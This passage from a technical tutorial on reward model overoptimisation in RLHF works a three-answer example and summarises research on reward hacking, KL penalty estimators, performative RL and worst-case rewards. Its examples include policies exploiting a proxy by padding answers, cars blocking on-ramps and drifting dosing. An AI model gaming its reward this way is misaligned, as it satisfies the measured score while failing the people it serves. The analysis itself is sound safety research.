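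| $t$ | Plain | Thorough | Padded | True reward | Proxy reward | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0.644 | 0.721 | 0.008 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 | 0.072 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.027 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.409 | 0.216 | 0.596 | 1.028 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.191 | 0.745 | 0.223 | 1.712 | 0.235 | 0.193 |

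At the start, it takes 27 answers to bring the variance down to the squared bias. At $t = 1$ it takes about five, and at $t = 2$ it takes only one. From then on, most of the error in even a one-answer gradient estimate comes from the reward model. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the run looks healthy to a developer who plots only that column.

### The rates are covariances

Differentiating the formula for $p_i(t)$ gives $dp_i/dt = p_i(\tilde r_i - \bar r)$. The mean of any quantity $f$ under the policy therefore changes at the rate

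$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[f] = \sum_i f_i\, p_i (\tilde r_i - \bar r) = \mathrm{Cov}(f, \tilde r)$$

Since the proxy reward is the true reward plus the error, choosing $f$ to be each in turn gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \varepsilon), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \varepsilon)$$

The two rates add up to $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)$, which is never negative, so the proxy reward can't fall along this path, although the true reward can.

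In the example, the true reward initially rises at a rate of $0.058 - 0.025 = 0.033$ and the mean error at $0.078 - 0.025 = 0.053$. So about 62% of the initial rise in proxy reward is error, even though the proxy and true gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The true reward peaks at $t \approx 0.93$, when the covariance between true reward and error cancels the variance of the true reward. Only 6.5% of answers are padded at that point. By $t \approx 1.6$, the true reward has fallen below its starting value.

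Suppose instead that the error were independent of the true reward under the starting policy. It would stay independent during training, because the factor $e^{t\tilde r}$ splits into $e^{t r^*} e^{t\varepsilon}$. The covariance would remain zero, so the true reward would keep rising at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, although some of the optimisation would go into increasing the error. For the true reward to fall, the reward model has to overrate worse answers by more than better ones, as it does with padding.

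The same algebra relates the gains to how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence from the starting policy grows at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)$, so early in training it is about $t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)/2$. The proxy gain is then about $t\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)$. Eliminating $t$, and writing $\rho$ for the correlation between the two rewards and $\sigma$ for standard deviations,

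$$\text{proxy gain} \approx \tilde\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \text{true gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma^*\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Both gains start out proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which is the natural horizontal axis for an experiment.

### The first systematic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of the true reward for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled pairs of answers according to which one the gold model scored higher, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold score as the true reward.

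They tried two methods of optimisation. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

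The coefficients differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a fairly severe test for a fitted curve. The reinforcement-learning form has infinite slope at $d = 0$, and they say it probably fails there. The tabular formula also suggests that the true curve should start as a straight line in $d$.

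Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A smaller $\beta$ moves the peak farther out, and raising $\alpha/\beta$ from 3 to 4 multiplies the distance at which it occurs by 2.7. More training data also helped, but the coefficients did not vary with the amount of data in a simple way, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

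In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same effect, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaks at a higher gold score.

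When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did allow a higher *proxy* score at a given divergence. The closed form shows that the equivalence with early stopping is exact in the tabular case, which makes their finding less surprising. They caution that the finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

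They also considered why the gold score falls at all. If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would be lower than predicted but would still rise with the proxy score, as in the covariance argument. They therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores become unreliable. Their example is a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so when extra length no longer helps.

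An obvious gap in the design is that a policy might score well on the gold model and still produce outputs that people dislike, and the experiment would not measure that error.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad and colleagues took up the question of data that Gao and colleagues had left open. In their theory, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the policy learns about the rewards only from $M$ comparisons and moves by a KL divergence of at most $K$, its expected gain in true reward is at most

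$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit gives the square-root law again. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal variables grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by about 24%.

The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with each proxy on 128 held-out prompts. For the smallest proxy, as $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a fit in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a fit in $M$.

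However, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these data don't distinguish it from the predicted law. The predicted law fit significantly better with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. Under both forms, returns to data diminish quickly. Each added block of comparisons also brought new prompts, so the result applies when the variety of prompts grows with the number of comparisons.

The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. The expected proxy reward then always equals the expected true reward, so optimising the proxy can never lower the expected true reward. Real reward models lack this property. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.

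### Rare errors are harmless for a while

Natural-gradient flow changes the logits of rare answers as readily as those of common ones. The padded answer's odds against the thorough one grow by a factor of $e$ per unit of time, however rare the padded answer is. Ordinary gradient flow multiplies each logit's rate of change by the answer's probability, so a rare answer's logit changes slowly.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies this ordinary flow and sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on the growth of true reward. Besides low scores below the initial mean, it counts errors on improbable outputs as benign. Let $\delta$ be the total starting probability of the misjudged outputs, $\Delta$ the largest error among them and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. The theorem compares a policy trained on the proxy reward with one trained on the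 true reward. Up to time $T$, their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) stays within $\epsilon$ if

$$\delta \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

The padded answer seems a good candidate because it starts at 2%. The theorem requires rewards between −1 and 1, so we subtract 1 from every reward, which doesn't change the gradient. With $\Delta = 2$ and $B = 1$, the condition becomes $0.02 \le \epsilon e^{-10T}$.

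For a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound covers training only up to $T = 0.16$. Past $T = 0.39$ it is uninformative, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two policies. To cover $T = 1$ at the same tolerance, the padded answer's initial probability would have to be below about 0.0000045, and each further unit of time divides that limit by 22,000.

The bound is very pessimistic here. Solving the ordinary flow numerically, the padded answer stays below 5% until about $t = 28$. In the meantime the policy moves from plain to thorough answers, and the true reward climbs to about 0.92, far above the peak of 0.649 under natural-gradient flow. But the padded answer still has the highest proxy reward. The true reward drops below its starting value at around $t = 43$, and soon afterwards most answers are padded. (The two flows measure time differently, so the peaks are comparable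 but the times are not.)

Under natural-gradient flow, making the padded answer 10,000 times rarer at the start delays its takeover by only $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ units of time. The delay is still useful, since it lets the true reward reach about 0.96 before falling. Whether an initially improbable error is benign therefore depends on the length of the run and the algorithm.

The same paper tested whether its categories help developers choose a reward model. It trained four small language models with RLOO against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. It compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores a wrongly ordered pair when the worse answer scores below the policy's mean proxy reward. This version was usually better at predicting which reward model would raise true reward most, though its correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.4. Giving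 less weight to improbable answers did not help consistently, so the rarity of errors did not explain why accuracy was misleading in these experiments.

### A wrong score can speed up training

Scaling each logit's speed by probability also slows the rise of good answers that are rare. Suppose the best answer is rare and a mediocre one is common. The mediocre answer's logit rises faster at first, despite its smaller advantage, and takes probability from the best answer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost all the probability, the gradient nearly vanishes.

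*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. In one of its simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. When trained on the true rewards, the policy gets stuck near the mediocre answer. When the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer without stalling. The theorem requires exact gradients and unrelated answers. If the mediocre answer's features resemble the best answer's, learning the mediocre answer can help the policy learn the best one.

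The mechanism can also be harmful. If a reward model gives a bad but common answer a middling score, the policy may stall at that answer, even though the best answer still scores highest and full optimisation would eventually reach it.

This affects the choice between partial and all-or-nothing credit. The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two formatting constraints. When the model met one constraint far more often than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with uneven starting rates where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to with all-or-nothing credit.

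### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Under natural-gradient flow, the proxy reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)$ and the true reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \tilde r)$, which can't exceed the product of the two rewards' standard deviations. The true reward therefore rises slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy produces, even if it ranks them all correctly.

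A reward model that scores the plain, thorough and padded answers 0.99, 1.00 and 0.00 has perfect ranking accuracy. A policy trained on it under natural-gradient flow soon stops giving padded answers, but then improves slowly because the scores of the plain and thorough answers differ by only 0.01. It reaches a true reward of 0.649 at $t \approx 5.8$, while a policy trained on the flawed reward model reaches it at $t = 0.93$. The first policy reaches 0.9 at about $t = 230$, compared with $t = 4.6$ for a policy trained on the true rewards.

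Razin and colleagues prove the general result for ordinary gradient flow and any policy that writes one token at a time through a softmax. The time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, grows at least as fast as

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. Reducing the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this lower limit ten times longer. A small variance makes the gradient small, which was already known. The new step in the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

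A stronger result holds for tabular policies. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than a model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model works faster because it gives clearly different rewards to the few answers that matter at the start of training.

The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to produce. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so ranking reward models without considering the policy can lead to choosing the wrong one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found cases where training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

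Multiplying every reward by ten increases the variance a hundredfold without making a reward model any better at distinguishing between answers, so Razin and colleagues normalise rewards before comparing models. High variance also doesn't show that a reward model is good. In the running example, much of the variance comes from the error on padded answers, and variance speeds up exploitation just as effectively as learning.

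### Small average error, large loss

Suppose the padded answer starts with probability $\eta$ instead of 2%. The mean error under the starting policy is then $2\eta$, which can be arbitrarily small. The policy that maximises the proxy reward still pads every answer and earns a true reward of zero. The mean error under the starting policy therefore doesn't limit how much true reward full optimisation can lose. Any limit must also account for how far the policy moves and how large the rare errors are.

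*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the size of rare errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

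The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold $x$ and raise the probability of proxy rewards above it to $c/x$. Those outputs add at least about $c$ to the mean. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{x}\,\log\frac{c/x}{\Pr(\tilde r > x)}$$

Suppose the tail probability is $x^{-3}$ and $c = 1$. At a threshold of 1,000, raising the probability of exceeding the threshold from one in a billion to one in a thousand requires a divergence of about 0.013. At a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.00003. If the tail probability is $e^{-x}$ instead, the divergence at a threshold of 1,000 is about 0.99, and it doesn't shrink as the threshold rises.

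If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting one can't have increased it much, so almost all of the proxy gain is error. The closed-form path also no longer exists, because $Z(t)$ is infinite for every positive $t$. A real language model has finitely many possible answers, so its $Z(t)$ is finite, but a few enormous scores could have a similar effect.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether reward model scores have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, gave scores that looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be about 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and gain only 0.026 in reward. They found no sign of a heavy tail, though their search covered a tiny part of the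 possible inputs.

Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can still grow when the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in real reward models the error depends on the true reward. The covariance identity leads to the same conclusion, since under natural-gradient flow the true reward can fall only if its covariance with the error is negative.

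Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward isn't enough to replace independence. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is zero except where the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks ordinary answers with large errors. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. By the shape of the normal tail it should be 1, but either way it stops growing, whereas with independent error it would grow without limit.)

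Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, account for how far the policy moves. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on familiar behaviour, so they require only a positive correlation $\rho$ between the two under a base policy. For them, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In the three-answer example this happens at $t \approx 1.6$, some time after the true reward starts to fall.

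Their main theorem bounds the change in true reward from below. For one-step problems such as answering a prompt,

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma^*} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{p_i(t)^2}{p_i(0)} - 1$$

where both standard deviations are under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when the policy produces answers that were rare to begin with. In the example $\rho$ is 0.47, and the bound follows the actual path quite closely.

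| $t$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | at least +0.009 | +0.014 |
| 1 | 0.19 | at least +0.015 | +0.019 |
| 2 | 2.1 | at least −0.037 | −0.034 |
| 4 | 26.9 | at least −0.536 | −0.407 |

A developer who could estimate $\rho$ and the divergence would know that the policy at $t = 1$ is better than the base policy, without measuring the true reward of any of the new policy's answers. Estimating $\rho$ does require true rewards for a sample of the base policy's answers.

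Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies without regularisation in five environments where the proxy correlated with the true reward, and in all five the true reward ended below the base policy's. It fell from 16.37 to 9.16 in the RLHF environment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In a traffic simulator, average speed was the proxy for short commutes, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the motorway go faster.

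In tasks with many steps, slight changes to each action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes care, one policy's doses stayed close to the base policy's at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The theorem therefore uses the divergence over both the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes. When the task is a single answer to a prompt, this equals the divergence over actions alone.

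A correlation measured before training also goes out of date. In the three-answer example, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the current policy is +0.47 at the start, zero when true reward peaks, and −0.52 at $t = 2$.

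## Decide whether the reward may be treated as fixed

In every run so far, the reward model gave a padded answer the same score whether the policy padded 2% of its answers or 75%. In practice, though, the reward often changes as the policy changes. Developers retrain reward models on the policy's latest answers, raters lose patience with a trick they see every day, and a KL penalty inside the reward changes whenever the policy does. The derivation of the policy gradient doesn't cover these cases, because its third line dropped the derivative of the reward.

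Other accounts of the theorem drop it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes in its proof sketch that the reward and transition terms don't depend on $\theta$, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says the theorem treats everything except the policy as constant.

### The term that the derivation dropped

Write the reward as $r_\theta(x,y)$ to show that it may depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule then gives two terms:

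$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

If the reward depends on the policy's parameters, the gradient has an extra term besides the usual one. The extra term measures how much the average score of the policy's current answers would change if the parameters changed and the answers stayed the same.

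A frozen reward model adds no extra term to the policy gradient, even if the model is badly wrong. Its average score rises during training only because the policy gives different answers. A reward that changes on a schedule, for example because developers raise a penalty weight every thousand steps, adds no extra term either, because the change doesn't depend on the policy.

The reward may be treated as fixed if the score of a *given* answer does not depend on the policy. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) considers controls that use different amounts of energy, and its gradient also contains a derivative of the reward. That reward is an average over the controls the policy picks in each state, so its derivative comes from changes in how often the policy picks each control, and the algorithm estimates it with the score function. The usual term above already covers shifts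 toward higher-scoring answers, so the extra term is needed only for changes in the score of a given answer.

Suppose the developers of the three-answer system keep retraining the reward model, and that common tricks get caught. Let the padded answer's reward be $2.2 - 10p$, where $p$ is its probability. At the starting probability of 2% it still earns 2.0, so the usual term for its logit is still $0.02 \times (2.0 - 0.67) \approx 0.027$. The extra term for the same logit is

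$$p \cdot \frac{dr}{dp} \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = 0.02 \times (-10) \times (0.02 \times 0.98) \approx -0.004$$

The extra term lowers the padded answer's logit because padding more often reduces the score of every padded answer. It penalises that loss in score, not the padding itself, so it pushes the policy to pad rarely enough that the trick keeps working.

Here the extra term is only about 15% as large as the usual one. It equals $-10p^2(1-p)$, so it is small while padding is rare, but it affects where training ends. Plain answers eventually disappear because they always earn less than thorough ones. Training on the usual term alone then stops when padded and thorough answers earn the same, which happens at $2.2 - 10p = 1$, or 12% padding. Training on the full gradient maximises $(1-p) + p(2.2 - 10p)$ and stops at 6% padding, where a padded answer still earns 1.6 and a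 thorough one earns 1.

### A KL penalty inside the reward

The commonest policy-dependent reward is also the most harmless. Many RLHF pipelines subtract a log-ratio from the reward model's score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The derivative of this reward with respect to $\theta$ is $-\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. It is non-zero for almost every answer, but it averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy because it is a multiple of the score function. Developers can therefore treat the log-ratio as a constant when differentiating and keep only the usual policy-gradient term without biasing the gradient.

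Other pipelines put an estimate of the KL divergence in the loss and use automatic differentiation, which holds the sampled answers fixed and so misses how $\theta$ affects which answers are sampled. The resulting gradient includes the extra term but not the usual policy-gradient term. When the estimate is the log-ratio, the extra term averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes this mistake and reports related ones in open-source projects and published pseudocode.

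Three estimators are in common use. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

$k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased estimates of the divergence, while $k_2$ is biased. $k_3$ usually has lower variance than $k_1$. These properties apply to estimates of the divergence's value, but training requires its gradient.

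The table shows the results of each estimator on the policy that natural-gradient training reached at $t = 1$, which pads 7.2% of its answers. The reference is the starting policy. The last column shows the expected gradient for the padded answer's logit. Training lowers the logit in proportion to this number times $\beta$.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Expected gradient | Padded logit |
|---|---|---|---|
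| $k_1$ | Reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the intended one | 0.087 |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | 0 |
| $k_2$ | Loss | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.087 |
| $k_3$ | Reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$ | 0.035 |
| $k_3$ | Loss | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$ | 0.052 |

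The estimator $k_2$ gives the correct gradient when it is used in the loss, even though it is biased. $k_3$ is unbiased but gives the wrong gradient whether it is used in the loss or in the reward. The gradients in the two $k_3$ rows sum to the intended gradient because one contains the usual term and the other contains the extra term.

Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, still restrains the policy, but Tang and Munos call this restraint incidental. It comes from the $w - 1$ term, which is there only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the divergence estimate unbiased but scales the restraint by the same constant.

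The reversed divergence also changes the optimal policy from one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ to one equal to $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c - \tilde r)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example with the original proxy rewards and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the intended penalty has 7.2% padding and a true reward of 0.65. With the reversed penalty, padding is 29% and the true reward is 0.49, which is below the starting value of 0.63. A penalty weight that worked with $k_1$ in the reward may therefore be much too weak with $k_3$ in the loss.

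With many tokens, another error arises from adding up the gradients of the per-token divergences, because this misses each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. Tang and Munos correct this by multiplying each token's score function by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward, just as policy gradient uses the return from that token onward.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an RLOO baseline. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward. The unbiased choice, $k_1$ in the reward, also produced better models, on both mathematics and college-level science questions outside the training domain.

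The collapse may have happened because, with $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty subtracts the gradient of the reversed divergence, which pushes the policy further from reference answers that it has nearly stopped giving. The instability with $k_1$ in the loss is harder to explain. In theory, this penalty adds only noise that grows with $\beta$. The Llama model was unstable at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1, so chance probably played a part. These experiments used an automatic check of the final answer as the reward, so they show which penalties keep training stable, but not which ones limit exploitation of a learned reward.

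All of this assumes fresh samples. When the answers come from an older policy, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient.

### A reward model retrained on the policy's answers

Retraining makes the reward model's weights $\phi$ depend on the policy, because the policy supplies the answers that people compare. The extra term is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(x,y)\Big]$$

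If the reward model depends on the policy, the gradient has an additional term for that dependence, which does not average to zero in general. In practice, developers work in rounds. In each round they freeze the reward model, train the policy, collect comparisons and refit the reward model. While the reward model is frozen, the usual policy-gradient term is exactly the gradient of the expected proxy reward, but it omits the current policy's effect on the next round's reward model.

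*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies the general problem, in which both the reward and the environment respond to the policy in use. It distinguishes a performatively stable policy, which is the best response to the reward and environment it brings about, from a performatively optimal policy, which earns the most when its effect on the reward and environment is taken into account. In the running example, the stable policy pads 12% of its answers and earns an expected proxy reward of 1.0, while the optimal policy pads 6% and earns 1.036.

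The paper's example has one state and two actions. If the policy picks the first action with probability $\theta$, that action's reward is $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and the other's is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$. Always picking the second action is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Picking the first action a quarter of the time earns an average of $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$ per step. The first action then has a lower reward than the second, but using it occasionally raises the second action's reward enough to increase the average.

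Retraining in rounds is not guaranteed to reach either kind of policy. If the developers fully optimise the policy in each round, the first round's policy pads every answer, because padding yields 2.0. The refit reward model then scores padding at $2.2 - 10 = -7.8$, so the next policy stops padding. With no padded answers to penalise, the score for padding returns to 2.2 and the cycle repeats, with the true reward alternating between 0 and 1.

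Regularising towards the starting policy with a KL penalty can stop the cycle. With a penalty weight of 1, the padded share after successive rounds is 7.2%, 4.4%, 5.7% and 5.1%, settling at about 5.3%. With a weight of 0.25, the share still swings between 87% and practically zero.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy of the regularised problem if the regularisation is strong enough for how sharply the reward and environment respond. For $S$ states, their sufficient condition on the weight $\lambda$ of a squared penalty is

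$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ limit how fast the reward and the transition probabilities change with the policy's behaviour. The paper also proves convergence for a version that takes one gradient step between refits. The constants are very conservative. In the running example $\epsilon_r$ is 10, so even with one state and no later steps the condition requires $\lambda$ above 240, which would keep the policy close to uniform.

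*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes an algorithm that reaches an optimal policy, whereas earlier algorithms aim only for stable ones. The derivative of the environment's response to the policy is unknown, so the algorithm estimates the full gradient by comparing the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. Under smoothness conditions and strong enough regularisation, every policy at which this gradient is zero is optimal. Applying the method to RLHF would mean collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model for each trial policy, which would be very expensive.

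A separate line of work adds the missing derivative to the reward model's update. *PARL* by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) treats RLHF as a two-level problem. The lower level trains a policy on a given reward function, and the upper level picks the reward parameters that best predict people's preferences between this policy's behaviours. *PARL* accounts for how a change in the reward parameters would change the policy and hence those behaviours, which ordinary retraining treats as given data.

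*PARL* adds terms to the reward model's gradient to account for how the trained policy will respond to changes in the reward. The policy itself still trains as if its reward were fixed. Calculating the policy's response requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for large models. On simulated robotics tasks, Chakraborty and colleagues report needing up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

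Later papers reduce the computation required. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) avoids second derivatives by comparing two policies, one trained on the reward alone and one trained on a mixture of the reward and the upper-level objective. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) observes that the best policy under an entropy bonus has a closed form, like the one for natural-gradient training, and differentiates it directly. The number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ then grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for the best earlier method listed in the paper.

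The two-level approach creates its own incentive problem because its upper level scores the reward parameters by how well they predict preferences on data that those parameters help generate. The upper level can improve that score by choosing a reward whose policy produces pairs that are easy to judge, such as one sensible answer and one piece of gibberish. Ordinary retraining doesn't favor such rewards because it doesn't account for the reward's effect on the data.

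### A worst-case reward chosen against the policy

Some methods train the policy against the least favourable reward in a set of plausible ones:

$$J(\theta) = \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

If $\phi^*$ is the worst case for the current policy, the gradient of $J$ is the usual term with $\phi^*$ held fixed. The chosen reward changes as the policy does, but Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, shows that this change adds nothing to the gradient.

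The extra term equals $(\partial\phi^*/\partial\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r_\phi]$, evaluated at $\phi^*$. When $\phi^*$ lies inside the set, the second factor is zero because $\phi^*$ minimises the expected reward. At the edge of the set, that factor may not be zero, but when $\phi^*$ shifts smoothly along the edge, the shift still has no first-order effect on the minimum.

In the three-answer example, suppose the plain and thorough scores could each be wrong by up to about 0.1 and the padded score by up to 2. Let the set contain all errors $u$ with $(u_1/0.1)^2 + (u_2/0.1)^2 + (u_3/2)^2 \le 1$. The worst-case error for the starting policy lowers the padded score from 2.0 to about 1.06 and the other two scores only slightly. The usual term for the padded logit falls from 0.027 to 0.010.

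If the padded logit rises slightly, the worst case lowers the padded answer's score further, but the limit on total error forces it to lower the other two scores by less. Weighted by the answers' probabilities, these changes contribute −0.0146 for the padded answer, +0.0126 for the plain one and +0.0020 for the thorough one. They add up to zero, so 0.010 is the exact gradient of the worst-case reward.

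The theorem has conditions:

- The set $\Phi$ must be closed and bounded, and must not itself depend on the policy. A set of reward models fitted to the policy's newest comparisons breaks this condition.
- The expected reward and its gradient in $\theta$ must be continuous in $\theta$ and $\phi$ together.
- The worst case must be unique. At a tie, $J$ can have a kink with no gradient, and the usual term can jump as the worst case switches from one reward to another.
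- The inner problem must actually be solved. If the training loop takes only a few steps towards the worst case, part of the extra term remains.

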